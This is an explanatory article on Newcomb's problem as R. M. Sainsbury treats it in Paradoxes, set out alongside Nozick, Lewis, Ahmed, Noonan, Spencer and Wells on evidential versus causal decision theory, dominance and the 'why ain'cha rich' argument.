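# Newcomb's Problem in R. M. Sainsbury's Paradoxes

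## The book, the problem and the two rules of choice

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when the outcome is uncertain. A person may open two boxes or only one of them. A being who is very good at predicting what the person will do has already filled the boxes according to the choice it expects. There is a strong argument for opening both boxes and another for opening only one. The problem is named after William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick credited it to him and first discussed it in print, in the 1969 paper "Newcomb's problem and two principles of choice".

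R. M. Sainsbury's *Paradoxes* is a textbook that explains Newcomb's problem from scratch in a chapter called "Acting rationally". The chapter's second half is about the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person choice with a related structure. Sainsbury is a philosopher of logic and language. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in 1998. Its profile, *Professor Mark Sainsbury FBA*, also records that he was Susan Stebbing Professor at King's College London and has taught at the University of Texas at Austin since the early 2000s.

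His book covers famous puzzles, from Zeno's arguments against motion to the Liar ("What I am now saying is false"). Sainsbury (2009), in his *Introduction*, says that paradoxes are fun but also serious, because they have accompanied crises and advances in thought, and he sets out to report a number of them and indicate how one might respond. The publisher's synopsis of the first edition, on a bookseller's page for *Paradoxes* (1988), lists general readers with no background in philosophy among its audience, but the reviewer of the third edition for Times Higher Education thought it was really a primer in elementary philosophical logic and advised general readers to stay away. The reviewer's complaint is about logical notation, so it hardly applies to the opening of the Newcomb discussion, which is in plain English with a few dollar amounts. *Paradoxes!* (2025), a course at the Jagiellonian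 University in Kraków, assigns the whole chapter containing that discussion alongside Nozick's paper.

### The editions

The first edition came out in 1988, though some references give 1987. The Texas A&M library's record of Sainsbury's *Paradoxes* (1988) suggests why. It lists 1988 as the publication year, but its control number begins with 87 and its date code stands for 7 August 1987, so cataloguers evidently had the book on file months before it appeared. *Paradoxes By R. M. Sainsbury* (1990), a review in the journal *Philosophy*, also dates the book to 1988, and the bookseller's page lists the paperback's publication date as 25 March of that year.

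A second edition followed in 1995 and a third in 2009. In the *Foreword to third edition*, Sainsbury says the main change is a new chapter on moral paradoxes, which he wrote after reading Saul Smilansky's *Ten Moral Paradoxes*. He put it second, which moved "Acting rationally" from third to fourth (pages 69 to 89). He also mentions small changes elsewhere, notably to the chapter on vagueness and the suggested reading. He doesn't mention the Newcomb chapter specifically, so he probably didn't rewrite it substantially, though he may have made minor edits.

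At least the statement of the problem is older than the third edition. In 2008 Jonathan Adler and Lance Rips reprinted "Acting rationally" in their anthology *Reasoning*, under the title "Paradoxes", and the problem appears there in the same words. (It is chapter 4 of the anthology as well, by coincidence, so a bare reference to "Sainsbury, chapter 4" can mean either book.)

### What Sainsbury means by a paradox

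Sainsbury defines a paradox as "an apparently unacceptable conclusion derived by apparently acceptable reasoning from apparently acceptable premises". *What, exactly, is a paradox?* (Lycan 2010) quotes this definition from the first page of the 1988 edition. The publisher's description of the third edition (2009) drops the first "apparently", but the word is worth keeping because it leaves open the possibility of accepting the conclusion. Good reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so in any paradox at least one of the three appearances is misleading. One can therefore respond by accepting the conclusion, rejecting a premise, or rejecting the reasoning.

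The paradox of the heap shows how this works. Removing one stone from a heap leaves a heap. Repeating that step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single stone is a heap. Sainsbury arranges much of his chapter on vagueness by the three responses. He places Peter Unger's view under acceptance, since Unger argued that there are no ordinary things at all, and so no heaps. On the epistemic theory, one premise is false because there is an exact number of stones at which a heap stops being one, though people can't know that number. Those who think that truth comes in degrees fault the reasoning, since a long chain of steps, each very nearly true, can end far from the truth.

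Lycan prefers a simpler definition, on which a paradox is a set of propositions that cannot all be true although each is very plausible. Resolving it means deciding, on principled grounds, which of them to give up. He reasons that a valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true, and that whoever presents the argument chooses which proposition to call the conclusion. He adds that Sainsbury agrees with him that paradox is a matter of degree.

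Cowie's *What are Paradoxes?* raises a different worry, about who is supposed to find the premises acceptable. If it can be anyone at all, paradoxes are far too easy to produce, because a sufficiently eccentric person could create one at will. Cowie also points out that premises can stop being plausible once people see what follows from them, so many real paradoxes would fail the standard definition. He argues that it doesn't help to say the premises are plausible if one ignores where they lead. He may well be right about the general definition. Newcomb's problem can be discussed without a settled definition, though it matters somewhat there who finds the premises acceptable.

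### The problem as Sainsbury states it

In *Acting rationally*, Sainsbury (2009) presents you with two boxes, A and B. You may open both boxes or only B, and you keep whatever is in the boxes you open. A very powerful being, the Predictor, has already put $1,000 in A. If he predicted that you would open only B, he has also put $1,000,000 in B. If he predicted that you would open both, he has left B empty.

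Opening only box B is called one-boxing, and opening both is called two-boxing. The two possible choices and two possible predictions give four possible results.

| Your choice | He predicted one-boxing (B holds $1,000,000) | He predicted two-boxing (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Open only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Open both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Sainsbury's version, the Predictor has "already acted", so the money is in place, or isn't, before you choose. He has also been "invariably accurate in his predictions about your behavior in the past". Jeff Speaks of the University of Notre Dame gives a different version in *Newcomb's problem*, a lecture for a course that uses Sainsbury's book. There the Predictor runs a booth at a county fair, with $10 in one box and $1,000 or nothing in the other, and you have watched him be right about several thousand other players. Someone at that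 booth could wonder whether they are really like the earlier players. Sainsbury's wording leaves much less room for that doubt, because the Predictor has always been right about the person now choosing.

However, Sainsbury does not say that the Predictor cannot make a mistake. A Predictor with a perfect record could still be wrong tomorrow, so all four outcomes in the table remain possible. If the Predictor were infallible by definition, the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes would be impossible, leaving only $1,000,000 and $1,000 to compare. Sainsbury's wording also makes the story harder to dismiss as impossible, because a long run of correct predictions about one person is strange but not incoherent.

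In stating the problem, Sainsbury also does not say what happens if the Predictor foresees that you will let a coin decide. In Nozick's earlier version, B stays empty if the being predicts a random choice. Sainsbury's readers can add the same rule without changing the rest of the problem.

### Why it counts as a paradox

Sainsbury says there appears to be a decisive argument for each choice. If both arguments are as good as they look, the first shows that opening both boxes is the most rational act, and the second shows that opening only B is. Nobody can make both choices, and if opening only B is the most rational act, then opening both is not. Together, the arguments therefore lead to the contradiction that opening both boxes is and is not the most rational act.

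That is a contradiction, so the first of the three responses, accepting the conclusion, is unpromising here. With the heap, one can at least accept that there are no heaps. (The book's last chapter asks whether any contradictions are acceptable, but Newcomb's problem is not an obvious candidate.) One of the two arguments must therefore contain a false premise or a bad step. Anyone who wants to solve the problem has to explain what is wrong with the argument for the other choice, because repeating the argument for their own, however convincing, leaves the other unanswered.

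Cowie's question comes up again here. Nozick reported that almost everyone found it perfectly obvious what to do, but that they divided almost evenly over which choice was obvious, with many on each side thinking the others were just being silly. Only one of the arguments looks decisive to such a person, so on a strict reading of Sainsbury's definition, that person is not facing a paradox. It seems better to say that anyone who has felt the pull of both arguments faces the paradox. For most people that takes a little work, mainly to see that each argument rests on a rule of choice they already accept in other cases.

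### Expected utility and dominance

The first rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, take each possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, if P(s) is the probability that the world is in state s, and V(A, s) is the value of doing act A in that state, then

EU(A) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × V(A, s).

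Speaks introduces the rule with a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins you $5 and tails costs you $3. The expected utility of taking the bet is ½ × $5 + ½ × (−$3) = $1, and that of declining is $0, so under the rule you should take it. Suppose instead that tails wins you $1. Taking the bet is then worth ½ × $5 + ½ × $1 = $3, and you have a second reason to take it, because you win money however the coin lands.

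Dollars stand in for value here. As Speaks points out, the rule doesn't specify what people should want, and someone who cares about other things can use those in the calculation instead. In Newcomb's problem, we usually assume that you want more money rather than less and that nothing else is at stake.

The second rule, the dominance principle, needs no probabilities. Under it, one should choose one act over another if it gives a better result however the world stands. The improved coin bet meets this condition, since taking it beats declining on both heads and tails. The principle doesn't settle the original bet, because taking that one is better on heads and worse on tails. It applies to fewer decisions than expected utility does, but where it applies it is very hard to dispute.

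Speaks gives an example of his own, in which you must call a fair coin. If you call heads, you win $5 on heads and lose $1 on tails. If you call tails, you win $2 on heads and still lose $1 on tails. Calling heads is better in one case and no worse in the other, and Speaks's version of the principle counts that as dominance too. Expected utility agrees: calling heads is worth $2 and calling tails is worth 50 cents. (In Newcomb's problem there are no ties to worry about. The bottom row of the table beats the top row by exactly $1,000 in both columns.)

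This agreement is no accident of the examples. Suppose that act A does better than act B in every state, and that each state has the same probability whichever act you choose. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × [V(A, s) − V(B, s)].

Every difference in the square brackets is positive. The probabilities are never negative and add up to one, so the whole sum is positive, and A has the higher expected utility. Under that condition the two rules cannot conflict, whatever the stakes and probabilities.

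So the two rules can conflict over the boxes only if the probabilities change with the choice. Accepting a bet on a coin doesn't make heads more likely, but the probability that box B contains the million does seem to depend on what you choose. The Predictor has never been wrong about you, so if you open only B, it is very probable that the million is there, and if you open both, it is very probable that B is empty. If you use these probabilities to calculate expected utility, the proof above no longer applies, and the result can conflict with dominance.

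## The case for opening only box B

The argument for opening only B is that your choice is very strong evidence about what B holds, given the Predictor's record. Since all you want is money, you should make the choice that almost certainly comes with a million dollars rather than the one that almost certainly comes with a thousand.

David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that one-boxers see the problem as a choice between a million and a thousand. What convinces them is a pair of plain conditionals: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I won't. (Lewis himself favored taking both.)

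### Evidential expected utility

To turn this argument into a calculation, one-boxers let the probability of each state depend on the act. Write P(s | A) for the probability that the world is in state s given that you do A. The evidential expected utility of A is then

EU_e(A) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | A) × V(A, s).

Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act for which this sum is highest. In Leonard Savage's earlier framework, each state had a single probability whatever the agent did. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with changing this.

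An example in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows why the change was needed. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she doesn't study and 1 if she does, because studying is no fun. Failing is worth −2 if she doesn't study and −8 if she does. Not studying is better in both cases, so dominance seems to favor it. But she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and only a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

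One-boxers think opening only box B is like studying for an exam. Two-boxers object that studying helps a student pass, whereas opening only box B does nothing to fill it. Evidential decision theorists answer that a theory of choice works better without the notion of a cause. Probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still argue about what causes are, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

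Now let p be the probability that the Predictor is right, whichever choice you make, and let each dollar count as one unit of utility. If you open only B, you get $1,000,000 when he is right and nothing when he is wrong:

EU_e(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p.

If you open both, you get $1,000 when he is right and $1,001,000 when he is wrong:

EU_e(two-boxing) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

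| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, when p is greater than 0.5005. The argument therefore works even if the predictor is right only six times out of ten. Sainsbury gives no figure for p, but he doesn't need one for this argument, since anyone who takes the Predictor's record seriously will put p far above the threshold.

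The threshold is so low because $1,000 is tiny compared with $1,000,000. If box A held $900,000, the Predictor would have to be more than 95 percent accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

Lewis gives a more general condition, which doesn't assume that the Predictor is equally good at foreseeing both choices. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. This can hold even if the Predictor is quite unreliable. Suppose he fills B for 99 percent of one-boxers and mistakenly for 98 percent of two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $981,000.

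The calculation depends on what "right 90 percent of the time" means. Schmidtz and Wright mention the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that the phrase could describe the percentage of the Predictor's predictions of each kind that come true. The calculation needs the percentage of people making each choice whose choice he predicted. Suppose that 1,000 people play and he predicts one-boxing for only 10 of them. Nine of the 10 open one box, and so do 99 of the other 990. His predictions of each kind are right 90 percent of the time, yet only 9 of the 108 one-boxers find the million. One-boxers still do far better on average, with about $83,000 against $2,100 for two-boxers, but these figures are very different from those in the table. If the Predictor has a perfect record, as in Sainsbury's description, both percentages are 100 for past games.

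The calculation also implies that you should pay to avoid free information, which one-boxers may not like. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines that you can either look inside B for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see, because once you know what B holds, your choice is no longer evidence about it. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left B empty. With a predictor who is 90 percent reliable, evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying up to $799,000 (the difference between $900,000 and $101,000) to choose without looking.

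### The riches of one-boxers

One-boxers also have a simpler argument. If many people play, nearly all the one-boxers will go home with a million dollars and nearly all the two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, says this is probably the most popular argument for one-boxing.

Ahmed and Price (2011) defend the argument in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. Their version, which Weatherson (2024) quotes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is roughly that one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see this. They conclude that one-boxing foreseeably does better, so a theory that recommends two-boxing recommends the foreseeably worse option.

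In Sainsbury's version, the Predictor has a record of predicting your own behavior, and those predictions may have had nothing to do with boxes. There are no earlier players to point to, so to use the argument you have to imagine many people in your position, or yourself playing many times.

Two-boxers reply that the Predictor rewards people for what he predicted, not for what they chose. Schwarz compares the payoffs in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper. Anyone who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by also taking box A, while anyone who left with $1,000 would have had nothing without it. Lewis says that two-boxers are not rich because the riches were "reserved for the irrational".

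Wells supports this reply with a variation on the game. An observer looked at you yesterday and put the million in box B only if he judged that you have blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes only box B every month gets $1,000,000 each time, and a green-eyed player who takes both boxes gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player is much richer, but only because of the observer's policy, and needlessly gives up $1,000 a month by not taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. The Predictor might use a brain scan to look for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, and he would then be favoring people with that property just as the observer favors people with blue eyes.

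The analogy is helpful, but a one-boxer can resist it. You know the color of your own eyes, so taking one box in Wells's game gives you no new evidence about the million. Wells acknowledges that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that game. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know the result of the scan, and your choice is excellent evidence of it. The one-boxer can therefore agree that the blue-eyed player is foolish and still think that you should choose the act with the better foreseeable return. The one-boxer can also admit that A was available. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she made the right choice.

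Lewis concluded, with regret, that this was a standoff. He had hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich, but one-boxers don't have to accept this. On their view, expecting a choice to come with a large enough reward makes that choice rational. A predictor could not even convincingly announce that he would reward whichever choice had the lower evidential expected utility, because the announcement would raise that choice's expected utility above the other's.

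Schwarz traces the disagreement to which players each side compares. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including what is in B, and among them two-boxers always do better by $1,000. He admits that he can't justify his comparison without assuming what the other side denies, and thinks Ahmed can't either. That seems right, so the riches argument adds less to the calculation than it appears to. Wells notes that the "expected return" of a choice is just its evidential expected utility, so anyone who assumes that rational people maximize expected return has already assumed the one-boxer's rule.

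Ahmed tries to resolve the standoff by attacking the claim that poor two-boxers never had the opportunity to get a million. He borrows a kind of story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in the debate about free will. Jones can press button M or button O, and O pays $1,000. A man called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern that always appears before Jones presses M. If the pattern appears, Black resets the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones knows all this. He presses O and gets $1,000.

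This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to opening only B. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, since Black never interferes with his choice. He also argues that Jones could not have pressed M without getting the million, because Black had made sure that nobody could. He concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get a million. A two-boxer will probably reject the second claim, because the pattern was in fact absent and the machine was paying nothing for M, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed it. Ahmed's conclusion is therefore conditional. It applies to people who already accept that, in Frankfurt's stories, someone like Black takes away an opportunity merely by being ready to step in.

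Another objection is that the riches argument would prove too much. Schwarz describes a bet devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. Betting on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and betting on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Either way, evidential decision theory recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them wins more and a losing bet loses less. In the long run, people who follow that advice lose an average of 70 cents a bet, while people who bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts.

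Weatherson offers another case. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it. The player says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has foreseen the player's plan guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, Up is clearly better. If it landed tails, evidential decision theory recommends Down, because the demon has probably foreseen it and the player then gets 44, compared with an expected 34 for Up. But saying Up on heads and Down on tails reveals how the coin landed every time, and the player averages 42. A player who always says Up leaves the demon guessing at random, sometimes wins 400, and averages 127. At least one theory that favors two-boxing recommends always saying Up.

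Weatherson argues that defenders of evidential decision theory can't consistently rely on the riches argument, since it would count against them here. He doesn't think the example refutes the theory itself. He also shows how arbitrary the ranking is. The evidential player would come out ahead if the top prize were less than 60, yet that prize is available only on heads, when both theories recommend Up. One-boxers would do better to rest their case on the calculation.

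### The committed two-boxer

Noonan (2015), in *Two-boxing is irrational*, argues for one-boxing without relying on average winnings. He asks what aim a two-boxer could have. By a committed two-boxer he means someone who has decided to open both boxes, and so believes that he will, but hasn't done it yet. The argument has seven steps:

1. All the evidence says that one-boxing goes with a million, so even a committed two-boxer has to admit that he will get something if he one-boxes.
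2. So he cannot justify preferring two-boxing just by saying that it will get him more than nothing.
3. Nor can he justify it just by saying that, whatever he gets, it will be more than he would get if he were to one-box.
4. He has no other justification.
5. If a committed person cannot justify his choice, acting on it is not rational.
6. So two-boxing is not rational for a committed two-boxer.
7. So two-boxing is irrational.

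The argument relies mainly on step 3, which depends on a principle Noonan calls RATGEN. Some aims can only be stated with a "would", such as getting more than I would if I did something else. According to RATGEN, such an aim justifies an act only if the aim and the person's beliefs together produce another aim that can be stated without "would" and that the act achieves.

Noonan illustrates this with a businessman who is obsessed with doing better in every deal than his rival would have done in his place. He believes that his rival would make $1 million on the current deal. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. His obsession and his belief together give him the aim of making more than $1 million. That rules out the easy deal, but it gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million, or $2 million to $3 million.

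The committed two-boxer wants to get more than he would by one-boxing. Having decided to open both boxes, he believes that B is empty, so he thinks one-boxing would get him $0. His aim therefore amounts to getting more than $0. But he has believed all along that he will get a million if he one-boxes, so one-boxing would achieve that aim too. Noonan argues that deciding to two-box gives him no reason to change this belief. If he is now certain that he will two-box, the probability of a million given one-boxing is undefined rather than lower, because one-boxing has probability zero. If he is less than certain, the probability is as high as before. A committed one-boxer doesn't have this problem, since his aim is simply to get a million.

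Step 3 is the obvious one for a two-boxer to reject, and Noonan agrees that a defender of two-boxing must reject RATGEN. This doesn't seem very hard. The businessman example shows that some aims work as RATGEN requires, but one example can't show that all aims must. A two-boxer can say that wanting the better of the two results actually available is an intelligible aim, even if he needs the word "would" to state it.

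Step 1 also looks vulnerable. In a footnote, Noonan concedes that the committed two-boxer, who believes that B is empty, must also believe that he will get $0 if he one-boxes. Noonan says that the two-boxer can consistently believe both this and the conditional about the million, because he doesn't believe that he will one-box. But then the two-boxer has a plain aim, which is to leave with more than nothing. He believes that B is empty, and only opening both boxes will get him the $1,000 in A. To answer this objection, Noonan has to explain why the two-boxer should be guided by the conditional that reflects the Predictor's skill rather than the one that reflects what he now believes about the box.

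## The case for opening both boxes, and Sainsbury's verdict

The argument for opening both boxes starts from the fact that the Predictor has already acted. Box B either holds $1,000,000 or is empty, and your choice won't change that. If it holds the million, opening both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, opening both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you get $1,000 more by opening both, so you should open both.

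This argument doesn't rely on the Predictor's record. Two-boxers can agree that he has almost certainly predicted their choice correctly, and that they will therefore probably leave with only $1,000. But since they can no longer change what is in the other box, they see no reason to give up the $1,000 too.

### When to trust dominance

The dominance principle can't be right without some restriction. In the exam example, it implied that the student should not study, which was the wrong choice. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give an even clearer case. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10, and she has excellent reason to believe him. Whether she comes back to a broken windshield or an intact one, she would rather have kept her $10. Dominance therefore implies that she should not pay, which is absurd, because a new windshield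 costs $1,000 and her payment determines whether she will need one.

Richard Jeffrey's example was nuclear disarmament, and Fernandes (2020), in *Problema de Newcomb*, assigns utilities to its outcomes. War is worth −100 to a country that has armed and −50 to one that has disarmed, since being conquered is better than being annihilated. Peace is worth 0 to the armed country and 50 to the disarmed one. Disarming is better by 50 in both cases. But if the probability of war is 0.8 after disarming and 0.2 after arming, disarming has an expected utility of −30 and arming has −20.

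In all three examples the act changes the probability of the state, and opening only box B also seems to make the million more probable. Nozick still thought the cases differed in an important way. As Fernandes explains his view, disarming can help bring about a war, but choosing a box can't bring about an earlier prediction. Your choice is a legitimate reason to revise your estimate of what is in B, but it doesn't influence what is there, and anyone who feels that it does has the order of explanation backwards. Nozick concluded that in cases like this one, dominance should take priority over expected utility.

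There are two ways to restrict the dominance principle. If it applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, it doesn't apply to the boxes, so it gives no argument against one-boxers. If it applies whenever the acts have no causal influence on the states, it does apply to the boxes and supports opening both. Both restrictions give the right answer about the exam, the windshield and the missiles, so those examples give no reason to prefer one restriction to the other.

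A one-boxer might also object that dominance depends on how one divides the possibilities. The columns of the table could represent whether the Predictor is right, instead of what he predicted.

| Your choice | The Predictor is right | The Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Open both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither choice dominates the other. If the Predictor is equally good at foreseeing both choices, the states are also probabilistically independent of the acts, so even the older formula for expected utility favors one-boxing. Fernandes credits Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit with a 1972 division of this kind. The two-boxer replies that your choice influences whether the Predictor is right. If B is full, you would make him right by opening only B and wrong by opening both. If B is empty, it is the other way around. These columns are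 therefore like passing and failing the exam, whereas your choice has no influence on what B contains.

### Causal expected utility

Two-boxers don't have to follow Nozick in setting expected utility aside. They can keep the rule and reject only the evidential way of calculating it. Let q be the probability that box B is full. Neither choice can fill the box or empty it, so q stays the same in both calculations:

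EU_c(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q.

EU_c(two-boxing) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is. The Predictor's skill affects only the value of q. Suppose he is 95 percent accurate and you are 90 percent sure that you will open only B. Then q is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so one-boxing is worth $860,000 and two-boxing $861,000. If you are instead 90 percent sure that you will open both, q is 0.14 and the figures are $140,000 and $141,000. Two-boxing is the better choice in both situations, though you should be much happier in the first.

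The general formula needs a way to separate influence from evidence. Fernandes traces one to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional:

EU_c(A) = the sum, over all states s, of P(if A were done, s would hold) × V(A, s).

Allan Gibbard and William Harper later explained how to evaluate such conditionals. They consider a world exactly like the actual one up to the moment of choice, in which you decide on A at that moment and events then follow the laws of physics. The Predictor filled the boxes before that moment, so in that world B holds whatever it actually holds. The probability that B would be full is therefore q, whether you opened both boxes or only one.

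The causal and evidential formulas agree as long as learning that you are about to do A doesn't change your opinion about what A would lead to. The student's case meets this condition, at least if we fill in the story in the natural way, because she learns nothing about how well studying works from deciding to study. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it, because once you learn that you are about to open both boxes, you should think it much less likely that opening both would get you $1,001,000.

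This gives two-boxers an objection to the one-boxer's argument. In a version that Fernandes takes from Terence Horgan, the one-boxer relies on two conditionals: if I took both boxes, the Predictor would have foreseen it, and if I took only one, he would have foreseen that. On Gibbard and Harper's reading, these can't both be true, because the prediction is the same in both imagined worlds. A one-boxer can answer that both are plausible on another reading, on which we ask what would have had to be different earlier for me to choose differently. But the one-boxer then has to show that this is the right reading to use when making a decision, which two-boxers deny.

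The causal view also has a drawback. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that causal theorists must sometimes call it rational to choose an act when a more desirable one is available. An act's desirability here is roughly how much you would welcome the news that you were going to do it. The chapter grants that, on the face of it, the evidential view looks more plausible on this point. Two-boxers accept the consequence. They agree that it would be wonderful to learn that you were about to open only B, but they think you should choose an act for what it brings about.

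Isaac Levi also favored two-boxing, but for a different reason. He argued that the story gives too little information to fix the probabilities, and that you should therefore choose the act whose worst result is best. At worst, opening both boxes yields $1,000 and opening only B yields nothing. This rule is very cautious, however. Someone following it would also take a guaranteed $1 over a gamble that almost always pays a million and occasionally pays nothing, so it seems a weaker basis for two-boxing than the causal calculation.

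### The smoking gene

A medical example illustrates the difference between evidence and influence. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives many of them cancer. The slight enjoyment you would get from smoking has a value of 1, and getting cancer has a value of −100. Twenty percent of smokers get cancer, compared with 2 percent of nonsmokers.

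Maximizing evidential expected utility seems to require not smoking, since smoking is worth 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19 and not smoking is worth −0.02 × 100 = −2. But giving up cigarettes would not change your genes. If r is the probability that you will get cancer, smoking is worth 1 − 100r and not smoking is worth −100r, so smoking is better by 1 whatever r is. It seems foolish to give up a pleasure merely to avoid a bad sign. Two-boxers say the same about the $1,000 in box A. On their view, whatever the Predictor detected in you is like the gene, and an empty box B is like the cancer.

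Gibbard and Harper told a story with the same structure about King David, who wants to take Bathsheba from her husband. Fernandes retells it. Genes and childhood experience make a king charismatic or not, and nothing changes this later. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly, and they also tend to be overthrown. They are overthrown because they lack charisma, though, and not because of their unjust acts. Taking Bathsheba would therefore be a sign that David faces a revolt, but it wouldn't help to cause one. (It would still be wrong, which is a separate matter from whether it would endanger his throne.)

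One-boxers usually dispute the analogy by asking how the gene causes people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving, and you can notice whether you have one. Once you know that, your decision is no further evidence about your genes, because among people with the same craving, smokers have the gene no more often than nonsmokers. Smoking can then be the rational choice on the evidential theory after all. Philosophers call this the tickle defense. Newcomb's problem seems different because you can't learn what the Predictor foresaw by noticing your inclinations. He has been right about people's final choices, presumably including those of people who changed their minds. Your choice is therefore still strong evidence about box B even after you notice your inclinations, so someone can consistently smoke and open only one box.

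The defense works only if the gene influences your decision through feelings you can notice. Otherwise, the evidential theory would still tell you not to smoke. The defense may also count against one-boxing. Ellery Eells, who developed it, argued that even the evidential rule recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a position Spencer and Wells call heterodox.

The chapter *Newcomb's paradox* (2016) treats Newcomb's problem and the medical case as having essentially the same structure, but notes that intuition supports dominance less firmly in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can attribute this to the strangeness of the story. Paul Horwich argued that intuitions about it deserve no special weight because nobody has ever faced anything remotely like it. A one-boxer can answer that people are noticing a real difference, since no craving reveals what the predictor predicted. The medical case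 is therefore good evidence that correlation alone isn't a reason to act, but it doesn't settle what to do when the correlation remains after you take into account everything you know about yourself.

### Two boxes without causal dominance

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers who think the usual argument for two-boxing fails. Its main premise is the causal version of the dominance principle, which forbids choosing an option that another causally dominates. One option causally dominates another if it gives a better result in every one of a set of states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells think it is sometimes permissible to choose a causally dominated option.

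Spencer and Wells begin with a problem case for causal expected utility. A predictor called the Frustrater offers you an envelope containing $40 or either of two boxes that together contain $100. If he foresaw that you would take one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he foresaw that you would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and taking the envelope never maximizes causal expected utility. But whichever box you decide on will probably be empty. Spencer and Wells think you should take the $40.

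The envelope isn't causally dominated, since each box might be empty. To get a counterexample to the dominance principle itself, they change the game. You press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receive what is in the box of that color. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The Semi-Frustrater has tried to put the money in the box you won't choose. She scans only half of your brain, so she is 90 percent reliable if you press with your right hand but only 50 percent reliable if you press with your left. Pressing with your right hand earns you an extra $5.

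Pressing either button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with your left, whatever the boxes hold. Both left-handed options are therefore causally dominated. Yet right-handed players average $15 (a 10 percent chance of $100, plus the $5), while left-handed players average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand.

This sounds much like the argument that one-boxers are richer. Their first answer is that one-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain $1,000. In the button game, everyone chooses in a room with the same $105 on offer, so the room can't explain why a right-handed player ends up poorer.

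Their second answer is that a measure of value can guide a decision only if you can know both which option you will choose and that it is the best one by that measure. In the button game, if you settle on pressing white with your right hand, you should expect the $100 to be in the black box, so pressing black with your right hand now looks better. If you switch to that plan, the reverse happens. Two-boxing doesn't undermine itself like this. If you settle on it, you should expect B to be empty, and opening both boxes is still better by $1,000.

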